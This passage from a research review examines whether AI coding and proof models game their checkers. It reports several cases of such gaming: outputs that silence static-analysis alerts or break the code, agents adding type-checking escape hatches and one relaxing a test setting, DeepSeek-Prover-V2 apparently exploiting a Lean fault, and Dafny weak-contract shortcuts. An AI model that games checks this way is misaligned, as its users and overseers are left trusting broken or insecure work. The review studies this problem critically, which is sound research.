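| A language model that judges the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's feedback led to a real but small improvement. The number of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 73 to 81, with three more in Python, two each in Go and JavaScript, one in C++ and none in C. The pass rate on the hidden tests rose slightly more than the pass rate on CodeQL, perhaps because the model also corrected other mistakes while revising the flagged programs.

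The language-model judge did worse, although its assessments showed more progress. With its feedback, the model passed six more Python tasks but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go, so the total did not change.

CodeQL's misses probably explain why its feedback helped so little. It missed about two-thirds of the insecure cases in CWEval, and when CodeQL missed a flaw, the model had no feedback to act on. Its alerts were still informative, since it flagged insecure cases almost twice as often as secure ones.

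FALCON's crash check and fixed rules gave the right verdict in 98% of the same cases, compared with 57% for CodeQL. This comparison favors FALCON because the researchers gave its verifier the benchmark's own attack inputs, so it only had to recognize a violation, not find a way to cause one. FALCON's advantage also shrank on larger programs. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in existing Python projects, its feedback raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model.

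### Reinforcement learning

A five-round repair loop puts limited pressure on a model, so Le and colleagues also used GRPO to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They had 655 training tasks and 164 held-out tasks, again with separate functional and security tests. The reward gave equal weight to unit tests and a security score.

Only the security score differed between experiments. It came from REAL's static detector, from SecCodePRM (a model trained to judge code security), from FALCON, or from the average of two of these. To save time, the researchers prepared FALCON's attack scripts before training. They also left out its language-model judge and relied on the crash check and fixed rules. They trained each combination with three different random seeds.

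| Source of the security score | Held-out score, 3B model | Held-out score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's held-out score eventually fell. The 7B model showed this pattern less clearly, but its final score with REAL was still almost 12 points below its score with FALCON.

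Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM gave almost the same results as REAL alone, although earlier research had found that cautious optimization against several learned rewards can reduce this kind of problem. One possible reason is that an average cannot penalize a flaw that both scores miss.

Adding REAL to FALCON raised the 3B model's score by 8 points, so REAL did contain useful information. The static detector probably caught some flaws that the prepared scripts did not trigger, while the scripts exposed some that the detector missed. Static analysis did poorly as the only security score but well alongside a check that runs the code.

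The models could drift from the starting model during training because the KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001 and training went through the same tasks 50 times. Models whose reward included FALCON drifted less. The comparison may favor FALCON somewhat because the held-out tests, like FALCON, run the code and so may miss some of the same flaws.

### What the falling score could mean

Le and colleagues describe the 3B model's decline as consistent with reward overoptimization. But a program fails the held-out measure if it is insecure or if it does not work, so the decline does not reveal what the model's code did. At least three explanations are possible, and separate measurements could help to distinguish them:

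| Explanation | Functional tests on held-out tasks | Security tests on held-out tasks | REAL's detector on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programs do less | More failures | Little change | Mostly clean reports |
| The programs contain flaws that the detector misses | Little change | More failures | Mostly clean reports |
| The model has memorized the training tasks | More failures | Possibly more failures | Fewer clean reports |

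The reward can favor programs that do less even when the detector misses no flaw. Suppose REAL's detector raises a false alarm about a correct, secure program. The program passes all its tests but scores 0 for security, so its reward is 0.5. If the model removes the flagged operation and the program then fails 40% of its tests, the reward rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. However, the program now fails the held-out measure, which it would have passed before the change.

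Memorization is plausible because the training reward comes from tasks the model saw 50 times, while the held-out score comes from new ones. FALCON held up better under the same settings, which suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation, although some rewards may be easier to memorize than others.

The paper's appendices cover the attack scripts, the verifier's rules and the results for each language, but include no analysis of the programs the trained models wrote. Le and colleagues write that static analysis can reward superficial rewrites that silence a warning without fixing the flaw. They cite two earlier papers for this claim and give no examples from their own experiments.

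### Clean reports for broken programs

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) compares what analyzers report with what happens when the code runs. It covers three methods for making models write safer programs. SVEN and SafeCoder train on examples of secure and vulnerable code. PromSec is the only one that optimizes against an analyzer during use, repeatedly rewriting the prompt until Bandit reports no issues.

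| Method | Clean according to CodeQL | Clean according to Bandit | Did not run correctly | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

PromSec had the most programs that did not run correctly, and its reports were the cleanest partly because broken code often leaves a scanner nothing to flag. Tessa and colleagues calculate that CodeQL overstated security by a factor of 7 to 22. That factor is a misleading measure of how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed, because it compares programs with clean reports to programs that are both secure and working. The table also lacks results for the same models without these methods, so it does not show how many programs PromSec broke.

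*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) did compare programs before and after. It tested the same three methods and CodeGuard+, the constrained-decoding method described earlier. It also included a manual inspection of programs from one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The model had written 146 working programs that at least one of three scanners flagged. After PromSec, 63 of these had clean reports but no longer worked. In 58 of the 63, the code responsible for the vulnerability was gone, and the other five did not follow the instructions.

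Dai and colleagues inspected 63 programs, all of which had stopped working, and found none in which the scanners had missed a remaining flaw. Their sample would not have included programs that still worked after a revision hid a flaw from the scanners, so the result does not rule out such cases.

Much of PromSec's damage was unrelated to particular warnings. With the same model, it broke 70% of the working programs that no scanner had flagged, compared with 43% of the flagged ones. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt may have removed details of the task. PromSec did less damage with GPT-4o, breaking 17% of the unflagged programs and 8% of the flagged ones.

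Scanners can miss many flaws even when nobody is optimizing against them. In the same paper, researchers examined a small sample of programs from a model trained with SVEN and judged 21 to be vulnerable. CodeQL found two, Bandit three, and a third scanner, Bearer, nine. A missed flaw in an optimized model's output is therefore weak evidence that optimization caused it.

Including tests in a repair loop can prevent some of the lost functionality. Blyth and colleagues built a loop around GPT-4o that also told the model about failed tests, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. More than half of the final programs still failed, so the fall in Bandit's findings partly reflects programs that did not work. About 5% of revisions introduced new security findings.

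Researchers had noticed several years earlier that code can pass an analyzer without being an acceptable fix. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) describes CORE, a Microsoft system in which GPT-3.5 proposed ten revisions of each flagged file and CodeQL filtered them. Fifteen Python developers reviewed 2,397 revisions that CodeQL had passed, and they rejected 1,321, or 55%. The researchers had told them to reject unrelated changes and anything they were unsure about, so a rejection does not mean the original problem remained. Most files still had at least one revision that a reviewer accepted.

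CORE also used GPT-4 to rank the revisions that CodeQL had passed, which removed many bad ones. Reviewers rejected 83% of the revisions that GPT-4 rated unacceptable, but they also rejected 48% of those it rated most highly.

### How models clear individual alerts

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* comes closest to showing what happens to a flaw when its alert disappears. In its main experiment, Semgrep checks the code after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The researchers compared each final program with one the same model wrote without this feedback.

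They tested three models on three sets of Python tasks. The table shows the share of alerts with each outcome, so a program with several alerts counts several times.

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert gone, program works and is secure | 0.9% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| Program stopped working | 22.6% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| Alert gone, program works but is insecure | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
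| Alert remained, or the original was already secure | 56.6% | 63.8% | 62.1% |
| Original did not work | 11.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |

The researchers call the third outcome "silenced". It would include programs in which the model had moved a flaw to where Semgrep could not detect it, but it also includes programs with a second flaw unrelated to the alert. Judging by the benchmarks' own security checks, the share of flaws that survived the removal of their alerts was therefore at most 6% to 9%. For the two Qwen models, broken programs were more than twice as common.

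The results for `eval` are especially relevant because many analyses cannot determine what it does. Semgrep, like Bandit, flags the call itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash received 33 such alerts and produced a working, secure program in 21 cases without breaking any. Qwen2.5-72B received 63 and succeeded in two, while 23 programs stopped working. At least in the successful cases, the feedback led the models to stop using `eval`. In another six of DeepSeek's cases, the alert disappeared but the program remained insecure. The classification does not distinguish programs that kept the same flaw in a different form from those with an unrelated flaw.

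The experiment also compared analyzers' results with separate judgments of security. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen partly because analyzers flag their solutions, the feedback raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and were judged secure rose less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across four kinds of analyzer feedback and three models, the first share rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the second rose significantly in only two.

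The researchers suggest that optimizing against analyzers can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. False alarms could also explain much of the difference between the drop in alerts and the improvement in security. On RiskyPy, 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure, so clearing their alerts could not make them safer. Asking DeepSeek to criticize and revise its own code, without any analyzer, raised the share of working, secure programs to 63.5%, almost as much as Semgrep's feedback did.

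The security judgments on RiskyPy are uncertain. A language model made them, and in a sample of 50 programs its judgments matched one human expert's on 74% and another's on 72%. The two experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

False alarms can also make a broken program look safer. BaxBench, another of the three benchmarks, tests web servers by attacking them. Its tasks require a network setting that Semgrep flags, and the models removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Without the setting, nobody can reach the server, so attacks on it fail. With Semgrep's feedback, the share of DeepSeek's servers that were successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%.

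### Direct evidence of hidden flaws

A limited search found no study that looked for reflection, `eval` or dynamic class loading in programs written by models trained against an analyzer. In the closest training experiment, the pilot by Sijwali and Saha, the penalty for Bandit's findings had no effect because there were never any findings to penalize. The published experiments therefore don't establish whether analyzer rewards push models toward these constructs.

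Researchers could start by counting such constructs before and after training. Reinforcement learning can change a model's style for other reasons, so they would need to compare the count with that of the same model trained on tests alone. Ordinary programs also use reflection and dynamic loading, so researchers would have to check whether the added uses concealed real flaws. Le and colleagues have published their code, so others could repeat the training with REAL's reward and examine the resulting programs.

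## Do coding agents switch type checking off more than people do?

Escape hatches such as TypeScript's `any` are visible in source code, so researchers can count them without knowing how a model was trained. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision, now submit many changes to public projects as pull requests, proposals that maintainers can accept or reject. In one sample of TypeScript pull requests, agents added `any` nine times as often as people did, though it is much less clear why.

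### The TypeScript comparison

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) uses AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests that covers five agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. To select requests that change types, the researchers first searched for type annotations and for words such as "generic" and "any". This cut the agents' requests from 33,596 to 1,083 and people's from 5,080 to 655. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the remaining requests and reviewed its own decisions, which left 545 requests from agents and 269 from people.

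Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The difference is statistically significant, but the effect size is small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.32. The standard deviation must therefore be about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Since a count cannot fall below zero, most agent requests probably added few or none, and a minority added many. The ninefold difference is a ratio of averages, and a few extreme requests could account for much of it, so it doesn't support the paper's description of agents as nine times "more likely" to introduce `any`.

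The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added.

Agents also used more type assertions and non-null assertions, both of which override the checker for a single expression. But they used more of every advanced type construct that Lee and colleagues looked for, including those that don't weaken checking, with a large effect size of 1.45.

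| Author of the request | Different advanced type constructs per request | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| Devin | 5.79 | 42.4% |
| Copilot | 5.57 | 33.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 | 60.3% |
| People | 2.66 | 25.3% |

Agents may therefore just have written more code that involves types. If they preferred escape hatches, these would make up a larger share of their type constructs than of people's, but averages per request don't measure that share.

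### Size, tasks and acceptance

Lee and colleagues do not report adjusting for the size of a change. If the agents' changes in their sample were nine times as long as people's, both groups would have used `any` equally often per line.

Other research on the same dataset suggests the opposite. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared accepted requests in all languages and found that people's were typically larger and touched more files. If that also holds for the type-related requests, adjusting for size would widen the gap. It may not, because the filters kept about 5% of people's requests and under 2% of the agents'. A few agent requests also seem to be very large. Ogenrwot and Businge's totals average about 18 commits (saved sets of changes) per agent request and 5 per human one, even though they report that people's requests often contain more. Such outliers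 could raise the agents' average for `any` even if their typical request is small.

The tasks probably also differed, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that converts an old JavaScript file to TypeScript has to write many new types, while a maintainer who fixes a bug in typed code may not write any. The researchers downloaded the data in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026.

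Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related requests and 25.3% of people's, which Lee and colleagues found surprising. These rates are hard to compare because about 72% of people's requests had no recorded decision, compared with 12% of the agents'. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of people's, so among requests with a decision, they accepted about 91% of people's and 52% of the agents'.

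There is little sign that maintainers favored code with escape hatches. Copilot, which removed more `any` than it added, had the lowest acceptance rate of the five agents, but it also ranked last in Ghaleb's *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), which used a larger sample covering all kinds of changes. Maintainers may also have accepted code without examining its types. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of the requests it studied, and on 98.2% of those from Codex.

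### Did the agents put compilation first?

Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". They had expected this from the start but did not test it. They counted constructs in finished code, which does not show whether an agent met a compiler error before writing `any`.

The counts fit several explanations for why agents add `any`. An agent might be silencing an error, or it might not have read the file that defines the right type. If it is silencing errors, it could have learned this from human code, where `any` is common, or from training that rewarded code for compiling.

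One could test the researchers' reading by replacing each added `any` with a specific type that matches how the program uses the value, and recompiling. If errors appear, the `any` was hiding them. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) does roughly the reverse for Python, replacing a tool's predicted types with `Any` and counting how many of the checker's alarms disappear.

The same paper gives some evidence that missing information matters. The researchers removed the type annotations from 12 Python projects and compared two tools for adding types, each with three language models. Aider, a general coding assistant, wrote 82.3% more standalone `Any` annotations than SALT, which uses static analysis to guide the model. The type checker raised similar numbers of alarms for both. So how often a model writes `Any` seems to depend partly on the tool it is used with. This comparison has no human baseline.

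### Suppression comments and settings

In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) counted suppression comments under unusually strict conditions. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 added types to two private JavaScript repositories, totaling 81,000 lines, from a single facility-management platform.

Pohle instructed the agents to suppress an error only when fixing it would change what the program does, and an automatic check compared the resulting JavaScript after every edit. The agents fixed or suppressed all 633 type errors, leaving an average of 409 suppressions. Pohle counts 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent silenced a bug in several places instead of once at its source.

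Hu and colleagues studied developers' suppressions in Python, Java and JavaScript, which could provide a human baseline. But a limited search found no study that compares the number of ignore comments in agents' and people's changes.

Studies of lint warnings do not fill this gap, because they count only the warnings that tools still report. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), 129 of 239 accepted pull requests from agents added at least one new Pylint issue, and 73 of those also removed an old one. These agents did not suppress every warning, though some projects may not have required a clean report.

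*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of running ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on code before and after about 302,600 commits by AI tools. It counts an issue as fixed if it no longer appears after the commit. An ignore comment can also make an issue disappear, so some of the counted fixes may be suppressions. The study also excludes configuration files, where a single edit can relax a check for a whole project.

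Ghaleb examined configuration files, but only those in YAML, and settings for TypeScript and mypy are usually in other formats. YAML files accounted for 3.25% of the files agents changed, and about a third of the edits to them concerned the automated builds and checks that run on proposed changes. Ghaleb did not count how many edits weakened a check or compare agents with people.

*Mid-Harness* (2026) contains one example of an agent relaxing a setting. A TypeScript error was making the tests fail, and the agent wasn't allowed to change the test files. A second model, which scores possible next actions, compared two edits to the test configuration that were meant to suppress the error. It reasoned about whether each edit would do so, and gave 9 points to the one that would work and 3 to the one that used an invalid setting. This resembles putting compilation first, but we can't tell from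 one case how often it happens.

### `unsafe` in translations to Rust

Translations from C and C++ to Rust provide another measure. C code often handles memory in ways that Rust's ownership rules reject, so a translator must either redesign the code or use `unsafe`, which permits untracked pointers. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that the rule-based translator c2rust put 97.94% of its lines inside `unsafe` blocks. Language models used `unsafe` far less. AdaTrans, which has a model repair its translations, left it in 1.19% of the programs that passed validation, or one program per run. A model without this help left it in 1.05%.

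A low figure can also mean that a translation does less. *Req2Rust* (2026) compares Claude Code with a specialized translation system on seven C++ projects. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| System | Projects that compiled | Tests passed | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7 of 7 | 69.5% | 0.3% |
| Req2Rust, first translation | 0 of 7 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Req2Rust, repaired without a check on `unsafe` | 7 of 7 | 91.9% | 5.0% |
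| Req2Rust, complete | 7 of 7 | 91.9% | 1.8% |

Claude Code used the least `unsafe` but failed many more tests. The difference was larger on five modules of the operating system OpenHarmony, where Claude Code had an unsafe rate of 0.03% and passed 45.4% of the tests, while Req2Rust had an unsafe rate of 1.07% and passed 87.9%. Rust code needs `unsafe` to call OpenHarmony's C and C++ parts. In the window-management module, Claude Code largely replaced these calls with its own variables, which avoided `unsafe` but left the module disconnected from the system.

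The two middle rows of the table are more direct evidence of whether pressure to compile encourages escape hatches. Repairs guided by the compiler and by checks of the program's behavior got all seven projects to compile, but the unsafe rate rose from 3.3% to 5.0%. A further check then reduced it to 1.8% without affecting the test results, so nearly two-thirds of the `unsafe` code was unnecessary for passing the tests. Some of the rise may have come from adding missing features. The repairs also did not change the model's weights, so they show how a model responds to a compiler but can't show what it would learn from training with one.

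Cost may matter too. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that one translation cost less than $0.71 and contained 14 unsafe constructs, while another system's translation of the same program cost $800 and contained none. The paper suggests that the difference comes from prompting the model more often.

No count can show by itself whether `unsafe` was necessary. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations that require `unsafe` instead of all the lines inside `unsafe` blocks, but acknowledges the same limit. One team's translation contained a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that repeated all of its logic instead of calling it.

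Agents can also avoid a violation by deleting code, and counts of escape hatches miss these deletions. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and asked agents to review and repair them. In 44 of 125 runs without an external checker, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the new feature along with the violation. Wynter's company sells the checker that the study evaluates.

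### The same model before and after training

Comparing a model before and after training with a compiler reward would help show which habits it learned from human code and which it learned in that training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on about 82,500 examples of translating, checking and repairing code, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. One part of the reward rose as compiler errors fell. The other was the share of tests passed or, where tests could not run, similarity to an existing Rust version.

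After both stages, the share of unsafe lines had fallen from 1.0% to 0.3% on one benchmark, from 1.3% to 0.5% on another and from 2.4% to 1.1% on a third. On the fourth, it was zero before and after. Training with a compiler therefore does not necessarily increase the use of escape hatches. However, Feng and colleagues give no figures for the model between the two stages, so the examples alone could explain the drop.

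With a reward for compilation alone, 97.9% of the translations compiled and none worked correctly. The model had learned to write trivial functions that only stop with an error. The paper gives no figure for `unsafe` in this version, but such functions don't need it. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar result for web apps. A reward based only on the compiler and ESLint raised the share that compiled to about 74%, but the apps displayed a blank page. Escape hatches probably become more useful when the reward also includes tests, because empty programs then score badly.

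A limited search found no published comparison of how often a model uses `any` before and after training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same TypeScript tasks, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for passing both the tests and the type checker. The tests would need to run despite type errors, or the first copy would also be rewarded for removing them. The researchers could then count escape hatches per thousand changed lines and check how many were hiding an error. If the original model already used `any` as often as both trained copies, that tendency probably came from earlier training, including on human code. If only the copy trained with the type checker used `any` more than the original did, the reward would be the more likely cause.

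## What happened when the checker was a program verifier or proof assistant?

Program verifiers and proof assistants leave much less unchecked than type checkers do, because they accept a program or theorem only with a complete proof. Models have still earned full credit without doing the intended work, in one case through a fault in the checking software and in another because the stated requirements were too weak. People have also used AI to find bugs in the checkers, but those models were doing what their users had asked.

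### How Dafny and Lean check a proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what a function requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its result, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets this contract for every permitted input. For example:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
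{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Dafny translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. If the solver can't complete the proof, the programmer adds hints, such as a loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop). This function needs no hints. But if the programmer forgot the second `ensures` line, a function that returned a·a + b·b would also verify, because for whole numbers that sum is never smaller than a or b.

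Lean is a proof assistant used for both mathematics and program verification. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or a model writes the proof as a series of commands. Lean's front end turns them into a proof term, which spells out every logical step, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step. The front end is large and is not meant to be trusted, since the kernel should reject any faulty term it produces. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

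### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In late April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes Lean proofs, in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and reported that it solved a record 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition.

A day later, a Lean user noticed that two proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper seemed to prove nothing of substance. Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion among Lean's users and developers, records how they traced the cause. Each proof called a command that searches for a known theorem to complete the argument. When the search fails, the command leaves a hole in the proof, and Lean should warn about it. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous July, in which a fault in the front end could suppress the warning and also keep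 the theorem from reaching the kernel. DeepSeek's testing setup apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it counted the theorem as proved when Lean reported no problem.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three such proofs. The 7B model produced two of them, which were the PutnamBench proofs in the paper. The third was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mathematics problems, many from school competitions. Lean's developers had already fixed the fault in newer versions of Lean, though Rute did not know whether anyone had been aware of it.

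When Rute first called the fault a soundness bug, another participant objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had never accepted these proofs. For training, though, the relevant checker is the entire setup that decides the reward, and that setup had a soundness gap because it reported no problem with unproved theorems. Rechecking exported proofs with the kernel, which Rute calls the gold standard in general, would not have revealed the fault by itself, because Lean had nothing to export. Checking which axioms each theorem depends on would have revealed it, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

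It is harder to establish that the model learned to exploit the fault. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, at first attributed part of the pattern to coincidence. Zhu then noticed that the 7B model had introduced an advanced concept "completely out of the blue" that helped trigger the fault, and concluded that the model had probably discovered the fault and exploited it. DeepSeek had described the same habit in its paper as peculiar to the 7B model, without recognizing the error behind it. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, had not seen the search command in any of that version's proofs.

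This evidence fits a habit picked up during reinforcement learning, but the discussion includes no training records, and three proofs are a small sample. Rute asked why the model did not use the command more often, since the command could appear to solve everything. Another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough. The fault also required an unusual combination of elements, which a model would rarely write by chance.

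### The ProofGate audit

DeepSeek released 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test problems and 222 for a separate validation set. Users ran several independent checks on them and found only one invalid proof. It belonged to the validation set, so the test score of 88.9% did not change. A second proof would not finish compiling on a laptop, but it passed on a machine with more memory.

*ProofGate*, a 2026 audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, examined 635 released proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B, a similar model. Every proof passed the audit's kernel-level check, and none contained `sorry`. These results seem at first to contradict even the modest finding above.

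The two results are compatible if the audit left out the invalid proof. The audit covered 438 DeepSeek proofs, one fewer than the company released. A Lean user who checked the full set in May 2025 found that 438 passed and one failed. The abstract does not explain why a proof is missing, but it is most likely the invalid one. The two invalid PutnamBench proofs were never in the miniF2F release. The audit is therefore good evidence that almost all of the published miniF2F proofs are valid. It does not show how often the model used the fault during training, when thousands of attempts earned rewards and were never audited.

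Yang and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which eleven of the Kimina proofs failed. Those eleven use a command that runs compiled code to settle a question, so accepting them requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, though this does not make them wrong. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the files released as miniF2F proofs were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, so there was nothing to audit.

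The audit found a more common problem in the theorems themselves. A language model that compares the meanings of sentences flagged 15.2% of the formal statements behind DeepSeek's test proofs as not matching the original problems. Human experts had found a similar rate in separate work, but the two methods may not have flagged the same statements. The mismatches also did not necessarily make the proofs easier, because a mismatched statement can be harder than the original.

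Some theorems are too easy to prove because their assumptions contradict one another, so any conclusion follows. Rute reports that several miniF2F versions contain such vacuously true theorems. DeepSeek-Prover can prove some of them. ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with the model, contained both false and vacuously true problems. In all these cases, the kernel is correct to accept the proof.

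### Weak contracts in Dafny

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used requirements like these to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs. The tasks were programming problems from the APPS collection, each already translated into a Dafny contract. The model wrote eight programs per task. A program earned full reward if Dafny verified it and partial reward if it only compiled.

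Tan expected some cheating and used a filter to guard against the obvious kinds. It gave no reward to programs that altered the contract or used Dafny's commands for switching off verification, which are escape hatches like those in the previous section.

The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. The thesis calls this "verified reward", but it includes partial credit, so the share of programs that verified must have been lower. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 53.9% while the reward on the training tasks had risen to 75.2%, a sign of overfitting.

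Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, logged throughout training. The answers had become short and repetitive, often just a line or two. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result not be negative. The model returned zero, and Dafny correctly verified the program. This is a specification gap, because the contract does not describe the problem the program was supposed to solve.

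In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract defined a helper function with the complete formula and required the result to equal the helper's output, so the model called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too. If the formula is right, the program still gives the user the right answer, but the practice harms training because the model earns full reward without learning to solve the problem.

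Tan inspected too few tasks to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts. The next step in the thesis gives a rough idea of how often tasks allowed them. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every Dafny task in a larger benchmark on its difficulty, on how faithfully the contract described the problem, and on how much of the solution the contract revealed. Of the 677 APPS tasks, 196 (29%) met Tan's standards, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the rejected 71% did not all have faulty contracts.

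After filtering, 1,149 tasks remained. Tan held out 230 of them for evaluation and trained two further models on the rest. One run repeated the original setup. The other used a 30-billion-parameter model, which could make up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure.

| Run | Measure | Before training | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
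| Filtered tasks, 7B model, one attempt | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model, up to four attempts | Tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The thesis's abstract presents the last two runs as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% through training with several attempts. That overstates the effect of the extra attempts because, as Tan acknowledges, the runs also differ in model size, training software, reward and measure. The 7B run also happened to end far below its peak, so comparing the two peaks would show a much smaller gain.

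The feedback seems to have contributed little by the end. In a sample of 320 logged attempts at held-out tasks, the model solved 90, 87 of them on its first try. When its first try at a training task failed, it often dropped the proof and submitted an empty or almost empty replacement. Tan concludes that the model became better at writing Dafny on the first try but did not become reliable at repairing proofs.

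Filtering made the rewards more meaningful but also rarer. On harder tasks, all the programs in a group often fail, which gives GRPO no learning signal. In the final run, Tan penalized obvious cheating with a negative reward for changing the contract or bypassing verification. The thesis does not report whether the model still found weak contracts among the filtered tasks. Some weak contracts probably remained, because the filter allowed a small amount of leakage and relied on another language model's judgment.

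In DeepSeek's case, upgrading the software closed the gap. Upgrading Dafny would have made no difference to Tan's model, because Dafny's verdicts were correct.

### Bugs that people found in kernels with AI

Kernel bugs are potentially much more serious than the front-end fault that DeepSeek's model used. If a kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, anyone can use it to prove any statement, including false ones.

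During 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs. In March, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A series of discoveries in Lean followed that summer. Most of the Lean bugs involve metaprogramming, a feature that lets a Lean file run its own code while Lean processes it, for example to add new notation or automate part of a proof. Malicious code can use metaprogramming to send the kernel an input that the front end would never produce.

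| Date | Class of bug in Lean | Role of AI | Did nanoda, a separate checker, accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on part of a definition | Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Missing type check for some recursive data types | Kumar built a false proof with AI assistance | An older version did, because of a separate bug |
| By 1 August | Several programming mistakes | An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity found them | No |
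| 21 August | Cached answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models found it, and an agent wrote two exploits | No |
| 21 August | Incomplete test of whether an expression is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models wrote an exploit | Yes |
| 21 August | Memory corruption in the software that runs the kernel | Not reported | No |

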